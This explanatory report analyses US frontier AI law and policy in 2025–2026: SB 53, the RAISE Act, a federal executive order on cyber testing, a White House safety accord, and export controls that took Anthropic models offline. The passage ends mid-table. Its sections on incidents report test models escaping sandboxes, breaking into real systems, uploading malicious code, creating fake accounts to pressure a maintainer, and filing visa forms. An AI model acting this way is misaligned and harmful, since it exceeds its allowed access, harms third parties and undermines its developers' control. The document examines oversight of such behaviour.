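After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to work out a policy for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In its June 2025 report, the group favoured transparency. Wiener took the same approach in SB 53, and the state Senate passed an earlier version of the bill 37–0.

SB 53 drops the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown switch and the compulsory audits. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the full text.

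A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it uses outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by the model without real human supervision, or the model evading control.

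The law does not set a minimum standard for the framework, so a company can write lenient commitments for itself, as it can under the EU's code of practice. But the company must follow the framework it writes, and if it makes a material change, including one that weakens its commitments, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Developers must publish a report on each new model by the time of its release, summarising the risk assessments and their results. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. This second requirement is one of the more useful parts of the law, because a model can do damage before its release.

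The whistleblower rules prohibit developers from punishing employees who warn the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. If an employee shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

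But these rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traced the narrow eligibility to late amendments. SB 1047 would have covered contractors and even unpaid advisers. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a breach of the law can still rely on California's general whistleblower statute, but that statute is less help if the danger is real and the company has broken no law.

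Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The technology industry lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after the legislature agreed to rewrite it, and she signed the rewritten text on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

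The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of its definitions and duties from SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the rewriting removed outside audits and whistleblower protection and lowered the fines.

New York went further than California in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will administer the law and can consider additional reporting requirements. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of who owns the company and whom to contact. The penalty for violating this rule is $1,000 a day. The office collects this information without judging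 whether the model is safe, so the requirement is only somewhat like licensing.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (final text, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Main duties fall on | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
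| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Same as SB 53, described "in detail" |
| Shutdown ability | Required | No | No |
| Outside audit | Every year | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees in safety roles | No provision |
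| Top penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

### A theft of model weights

Suppose that on March 1, 2027 a large developer discovers that hackers have copied the weights of a frontier model it sells in both states. Neither law requires it to report the theft, because under both, unauthorised access to weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 1047 would have required a report by March 4 if the theft had demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

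The deadlines start to run at 9 a.m. on March 10, when the developer learns that the thieves have used the model to disable a hospital's computers, that a patient has died, and that the thieves are now attacking other hospitals.

| Deadline | Whom the developer must tell | Law |
|---|---|---|
| March 11, 9 a.m. | Police or another suitable authority, because more lives are at risk | Both |
| March 13, 9 a.m. | The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | RAISE |
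| March 25 | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 |

If the developer tells nobody, California can seek up to $1 million for the missing report, and New York can seek another $1 million if this is the company's first violation there. Courts might count the missed 24-hour warning separately, which would raise the limits to $2 million in California and $4 million in New York. Every company in this group has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Under SB 1047, the limit for a first violation would have been $50 million if the computing for the model had cost $500 million.

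The developer would face no penalty under the reporting rules for staying silent between March 1 and March 10. It could still be liable if it had ignored the security measures in its own framework or misled the public about how it managed catastrophic risk.

### Enforcement so far

The first real test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. California said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, Pho reported, and Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. The law's definitions may explain the state's view, since most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state would have had a better case for treating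 the hack as reportable under SB 1047, whose list of incidents included a model acting on its own and a critical failure of technical controls.

Attorney General Rob Bonta nevertheless announced a formal inquiry into the break-in in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The suit also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and being a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

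The public nuisance claim rests on an old legal doctrine about conduct that endangers a whole community, so it does not depend on SB 53, which leaves developers' duties under other laws in place. If the claim succeeds, older law may threaten developers more than SB 53's penalties do.

California can still tighten the new law. By January 1, 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, though the legislature would have to make any changes. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the way California carries out the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

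### The federal attempt to override state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. The ban covered all AI systems, so it also alarmed people who cared about chatbots or automated hiring but not frontier models. Its backers in the Senate offered to cut it to five years, but in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. Opposition to preemption was weaker than that vote suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to drop it once the compromise had collapsed.

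The White House then tried other ways to limit state AI laws. In its action plan that July, it told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones, CSIS reports. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a law was unconstitutional or conflicted with existing federal law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

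In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a short framework for a national AI law that would set light rules and preempt existing and future state laws. The framework had no legal force, and New York finished rewriting RAISE the same month. Later bills in Congress would combine preemption with federal duties for frontier developers.

### One national rule or many state ones

Supporters of preemption point out that a company trains one model for the whole country and can't sensibly make a separate version for California. The strictest large state can therefore set the rules for everyone, including people who have no vote there. Definitions and deadlines that differ between states also create more legal work, and state officials lack the classified intelligence that federal agencies have about foreign hackers and weapons. California's legislature accepted part of this reasoning for its own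 cities. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

The complaint about conflicting rules is weak for the frontier laws passed so far. SB 53 and RAISE use the same compute threshold, revenue limit and definition of catastrophic risk. Where they differ, a developer can follow the stricter one. For example, a report sent to both states within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's. According to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Hochul said the New York law helped to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has since passed a similar law. The Illinois law also requires outside audits, which cost money but don't stop a company from obeying the other two states' laws.

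The complaint could become stronger if several states set their own minimum standards for safety frameworks, because a developer might then have to satisfy regulators who disagreed about what makes a model safe. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, a follow-up bill, would require the state's regulator to set such standards by July 2028.

State politicians mostly say they are acting because Congress hasn't. Newsom wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach might be justified "especially absent federal action by Congress". When he signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states and again mentioned the lack of a federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. CSIS says the states' experiments have been useful to the federal government, since the most burdensome bills failed and the modest ones became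 law.

Both sides could accept a federal law that matched or exceeded the state requirements. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and both states can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. The ten-year ban would have removed the states' rules on frontier models without replacing them, at a time when the federal government had none of its own.

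## The June 2026 US executive order and the company commitments that followed

The Trump administration spent 2025 removing obligations on AI developers. On June 2, 2026, it issued Executive Order 14409 to ask the same developers for early government access to their most capable models, mainly because one model had turned out to be very good at hacking. Participation is voluntary, and the tests under the order cover only cyber abilities. Over the summer, developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computers during tests, a problem the order does little to address. The White House responded with a voluntary accord and a task force, and by early December it had named no penalty for companies that ignore either.

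### Mythos Preview and the warning to banks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them with little human help. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to a limited group of partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

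Some scepticism was reasonable, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it. AISI's tests that month independently supported the claim, at least for attacks on small, weakly defended networks.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large US banks to warn them about the model. Banks run a lot of old software and share many suppliers, and trouble at one can spread to others through the payment system. This worry influenced the executive order. The order names the Treasury, which has no special expertise in AI, first among the agencies told to set up the testing scheme, and it lists community banks among the organisations that should get help with their defences.

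Mythos also exposed a gap in the government's position. Anthropic alone had decided which organisations would get a head start on hackers. CAISI could test a model if the developer agreed, but it had no say in who else received it.

The administration presented its answer as partnership rather than regulation. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) argued that the government should "partner with innovators", not stifle them, and described the new problem as one of cyber and national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes an apparent shift from AI safety under Biden to AI security. Framing the problem as security made it easier for an administration that had mocked safety rules to ask for tests,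 although Biden's order had also asked about hacking.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but postponed the signing until June 2. Earlier versions would have given the government 90 days to review a model, and one would have made the review mandatory. Under the signed order, the government can request up to 30 days, and developers choose whether to participate.

Those sixty days matter because a rival could easily release something better while a company waits the full 90. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking task that models can complete grows by about 55% in 90 days and 16% in 30.

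The government lost less than it may seem when the window was cut to 30 days. AISI took four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on the institute's hardest range, so 30 days is enough to run existing tests, though far too short to build new ones, since that range took five months to build. The shorter window can therefore work if the agencies keep harder tests ready.

Dropping the mandatory version was probably the greater loss, because a developer with something to hide can now decline to take part. But it also spared the administration the legal argument over Biden's reporting rules, since officials don't need a statute to ask companies to cooperate voluntarily.

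### How Section 3 works

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber defence agency (CISA) 60 days to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers.

The benchmarking process measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets the threshold at which it becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials. Read strictly, the order's wording here lets the director choose the threshold but leaves open who applies it to each model. This hardly matters in practice, because whoever sets a secret threshold and runs the secret tests will also decide which models reach it.

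The NSA is a sensible choice in some ways, because it knows how foreign states attack US networks and can build tests from that knowledge. But it also breaks into foreign networks, and a model that finds unknown flaws would help it do so. Three days after the order, according to the Congressional Research Service, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA may therefore want to use the same models whose danger it judges. CAISI, which already had testing agreements with developers, has a smaller role. The lead agencies must consult its parent department, Commerce, about the scheme, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult Commerce about the threshold.

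Under the framework, a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access.

Suppose a developer wants to give a new model to its partners on September 30. It asks for an assessment during the summer, and the NSA finds that the model is covered. Government testers could then have the model from August 31. They examine it during September, while officials and the developer agree on which banks, utilities and software companies will be partners. The partners get the model on September 30 and start repairing their systems.

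The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. The order provides no further review before public release, even if the developer has improved the model in the meantime. This is a weakness because Mythos Preview became noticeably better at AISI's tests within weeks. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer the government a single week and still be within the framework.

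Section 3 also does not specify what happens if the tests go badly. Officials could ask the developer to wait or to add safeguards, but the framework gives them no power to require either. The tests may be most useful as an early warning, since agencies that know what a model can do have time to protect their own networks.

Having the government and developers choose partners together turns Anthropic's handling of Mythos into government policy. It could get a strong defensive tool to organisations that a developer might overlook, such as the rural hospitals mentioned in the order. But early access is also worth money, because a software company that gets a model a month before its competitors can fix its products first and advertise the fact. The administration says in a White House fact sheet that it is "not in the business of picking winners and losers", which is hard to reconcile with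 helping to choose who gets early access.

The last part of Section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This protects developers less than it appears to, because it limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and Section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a company that felt it was being made to wait for permission could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer. Ten days after the order, the government used export-control law to block foreign access to two Anthropic models, which was consistent with the order.

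### The rest of the order, and its gaps

Much of the order is about defence. It told agencies to strengthen military and civilian networks within 30 days and to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning for flaws, check which are real and decide which to patch first. Without this coordination, if dozens of companies scan the same popular software with similar models, its maintainers will receive many duplicate reports, mixed with false alarms.

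It isn't clear who will pay for this. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service notes in a briefing that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. Without enough engineers, a clearinghouse could make things worse by collecting unpatched flaws in one place. The Congressional Research Service also warns that sensitive model details and threat data held in federal systems could attract attackers.

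It also lists three ways the voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might refuse to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The narrowness of the criteria looks the most serious, because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would not be covered.

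### The August framework

The agencies completed the framework in August, and the White House kept it secret. The public therefore doesn't know how high the threshold is, which developers have joined, or what they have promised.

Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a hostile state could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. The order therefore requires a classified benchmarking process, but it doesn't require the framework to be classified. The government could have published the procedure, including who applies, how long an answer takes and whether a developer can dispute the answer, without revealing the test questions.

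The order did not make clear which models it covered, and the secrecy made this worse for companies outside the talks. OpenAI or Anthropic can ask the officials they deal with regularly, but a smaller developer might not know it was near the threshold until an official contacted it. A bank or hospital that relies on a model cannot find out whether the government has examined it.

Secrecy also makes the scheme hard to judge. If a covered model later helps with a serious attack, Congress will want to know whether the developer refused to take part, the testers missed the danger, or officials knew of the danger but could do nothing. Each failure needs a different remedy. Publishing how many models were assessed and how many developers took part would help, and would tell an attacker little.

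### Models that entered real systems

In July, while the agencies were finishing the framework, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta reported an incident in August, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during tests.

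In the Anthropic cases, the models were supposed to attack simulated targets, and their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic also faulted the models, concluding that they had discounted evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

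Government testers had a similar experience. AISI reported in October that during one of its own tests in July, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found that no harm resulted. Agencies that test powerful models under the American scheme could also cause the kind of incident they are trying to prevent.

The order would have done little to prevent these incidents. Its framework prepares for the release of finished models to partners, but a model can break into a computer system months earlier, while its developer is still testing it. Section 4 directs prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI to break into computers. A developer whose model did so against the developer's wishes doesn't fit that description very well.

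A class action over the Hugging Face break-in may clarify developers' civil liability. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law and argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. If courts accept that argument, developers will have a strong financial reason to contain their tests properly, whatever the federal government does.

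On the afternoon of September 29, the heads of the leading AI companies agreed at the White House to police themselves. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The report strengthened the case against relying on developers' own judgement.

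### The Joint Commitment

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Trump. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because Trump had decided to rename AI and signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to use the new term. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign.

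The text, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
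2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that the wording about hacking responds to the summer's disclosures. The accord's first layer also applies during training, which the June order does not cover.

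Banks use a similar structure, in which one group manages a risk, another checks its work, and auditors report to the board. This makes it harder for an executive to quietly ignore a warning, which is what the Times described at OpenAI. No law requires the external audit, but it is an advance on the 2023 commitments and on the frontier laws of California and New York, none of which provided for outside audits.

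The accord's weakness is that the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a developer's rule is that staff review a model's network traffic every Monday, an auditor could confirm that they do and write a favourable report, even though a model that escaped on Tuesday would have six days before anyone looked. Financial auditors at least check accounts against standards that the company didn't write. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards, which would help if the standards were demanding.

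| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | Joint Commitment, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Mainly those above 10^26 training operations | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Frontier models, with no numerical threshold |
| Main dangers | Weapons, hacking, evading control | Hacking | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, unintended access |
| Who examines the model | The developer, which reports its results | Federal agencies | The developer and an auditor it hires |
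| Legal force | Mandatory reports | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

The accord adds little for the four signatories that had already accepted the safety chapter of the EU's code. It may change more at Meta, which had refused to sign the code.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He argued that outsiders would struggle to do the job, telling reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". This argument isn't persuasive, because AISI and CAISI had been testing models from outside for about two years. It also seems inconsistent with the accord's third layer, which depends on outsiders being able to do this work.

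Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for slower AI development that month, described the commitments as only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the same phrase. Basu reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated them as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Both readings are consistent with the signed text, which says that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

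Outside commentators also disagreed. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the commitment a positive step in many ways, but one that left other questions unanswered. Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risk. The events of the summer favor Pascal's view, because the companies already had strong reasons to avoid breaking into strangers' computers and several of them did it anyway.

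### The task force and the demand for reports

On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

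The task force had its first case within a week, when Anthropic told the State Department on October 8 that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model had not compromised any of the department's systems. The next day the task force announced that AI companies must disclose and fix such incidents, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

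Twenty unprocessed visa forms did far less damage than the break-in at Hugging Face, but they involved a government department, which learned of the first one about five months late. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called the demand a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI developers.

The demand was also a shift for the administration. Less than two years after Trump revoked Biden's reporting duties, his task force was telling developers to report again, without a new statute or regulation behind it. Biden's rules had a debatable legal basis, but they specified what companies had to report and when. The October statement left developers to guess whether a harmless test error counts and how long they can wait before "delayed notification" becomes an offence.

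Michael is supposed to fill in some of these details. He will build a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". This list is broader than the June order's and brings back two of the dangers that Biden's order had covered. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

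### Deadlines without penalties

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force met the six signatories. SpaceX attended for xAI, which it owns. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
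| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check. By early January, anyone will be able to ask whether OpenAI has hired an auditor and who it is. But the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have little to audit. The board committees will also have hardly any compliance to review, because their reviews are due by the day the standards take effect.

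The wording of the commitments also varies in strength. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed" to having minimum standards but will only "aim" to have their boards meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out, so a company could meet every deadline in the table before anyone outside it had completed an assessment of a model.

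A company that misses a deadline faces no fine and no delay to its next release. It might face bad publicity, which matters more to a company selling to banks and hospitals than to one selling chips. Ferguson's agency can already act against businesses that deceive their customers, so a company would be taking a legal risk if it advertised an audit it had never commissioned, but probably not if it admitted it was late.

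The government has other ways to apply pressure. In its July briefing, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress look at the voluntary scheme alongside the administration's decision to make Anthropic suspend access to a model, and consider how that decision affects companies' willingness to comply. A developer thinking of skipping its audit has to consider that officials might use an unrelated law against its next model. This risk gives companies some reason to keep their promises, but they can't know in advance what would provoke such a response or how long it would last.

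## The export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public could not use Fable again until July 1. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) described the order as the most significant US step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Ten days before Commerce acted, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which made government testing voluntary. The department relied on export law instead, although many lawyers doubt that typing a question into a chatbot counts as receiving an export.

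### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. The US government, Britain's AISI and private firms had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

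Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a weakness in Fable's safeguards, which concerned officials. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed.

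The order took effect immediately. Blocking internet addresses outside the United States would not have kept out foreign nationals inside the country, such as a German student in Boston, and checking every user's citizenship would have taken far longer than an evening. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It certainly made the disruption the order caused obvious. But with criminal penalties at stake, cautious lawyers would probably have recommended a shutdown anyway.

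Over the following days, Anthropic's technical staff met officials repeatedly, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On June 26 Lutnick eased them for Mythos 5 only. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that organisations on an approved list could use the model again, including their foreign employees, as could Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

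Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models. Fable came back on July 1 with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter dealt with the reported weakness in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

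Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. It isn't clear which of these promises officials insisted on. Together, the promises go further than the voluntary tests in the June 2 order, which do not require a developer to pay for any of the government's work.

### How dangerous was Fable?

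The government never published a full explanation. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, gave the most detailed account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the weakness, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He presented the export order as a reluctant last resort.

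Lutnick gave a related reason in his letter, the fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that the weakness was narrow and gave users nothing they could not already get from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It said that no developer could make safeguards perfect and that withdrawing models over flaws of this size would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

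These two positions differ on when to control a model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes an incremental-risk test, based on whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do, from a capability test, based only on whether the model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence depends on the incremental-risk test. Supporters of the capability test can reply that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof of extra danger may act too late. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that could alarm an official, so the capability test could justify controlling almost all of them.

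On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about the weakness itself. It named the weaker models it compared with Fable, so other researchers could repeat the comparison, while the government released no analysis. Still, a short pause for Fable would have been defensible, because officials had a worrying report about a three-day-old model and could not check everything in an afternoon.

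The restriction on Mythos 5 is harder to explain. That version already had fewer safeguards and only selected partners could use it, so a weakness in Fable's safeguards did not make Mythos more dangerous. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which would explain the decision better. But that report relied on one source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

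### The powers behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce control exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Kessler runs, applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick cited one power from the act and one from the regulations, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

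The act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The regulations let BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular item when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

BIS does this by sending an "is informed" letter, which informs a company of a new duty. The letter is private and takes effect at once, without the public consultation that often comes before a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Kessler told the House committee that the letters don't need the sign-off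 from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application may involve, and that Commerce had not sought an interagency review in this case.

An unusually fast power makes sense when a shipment of chips is about to leave for a military laboratory, but the letter to Anthropic was much broader. The rule on military intelligence covers users in a list of countries, and Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals from every country, including close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for the fear, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

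The order also reached foreigners inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the country, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in Texas who shows controlled chip designs to a French colleague may have exported them to France. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons under this rule.

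### Whether using a model online is an export

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. If a French engineer in Texas asks Fable to correct some software, the question goes to a data centre and an answer comes back. The model's weights stay on the server, and the engineer never sees them or the source code. If the engineer asks from Paris, the answer crosses a border but the model does not.

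Commerce could try to control three different things, and the law fits them unequally well.

| What Commerce might control | Whom it would affect | How well the law fits |
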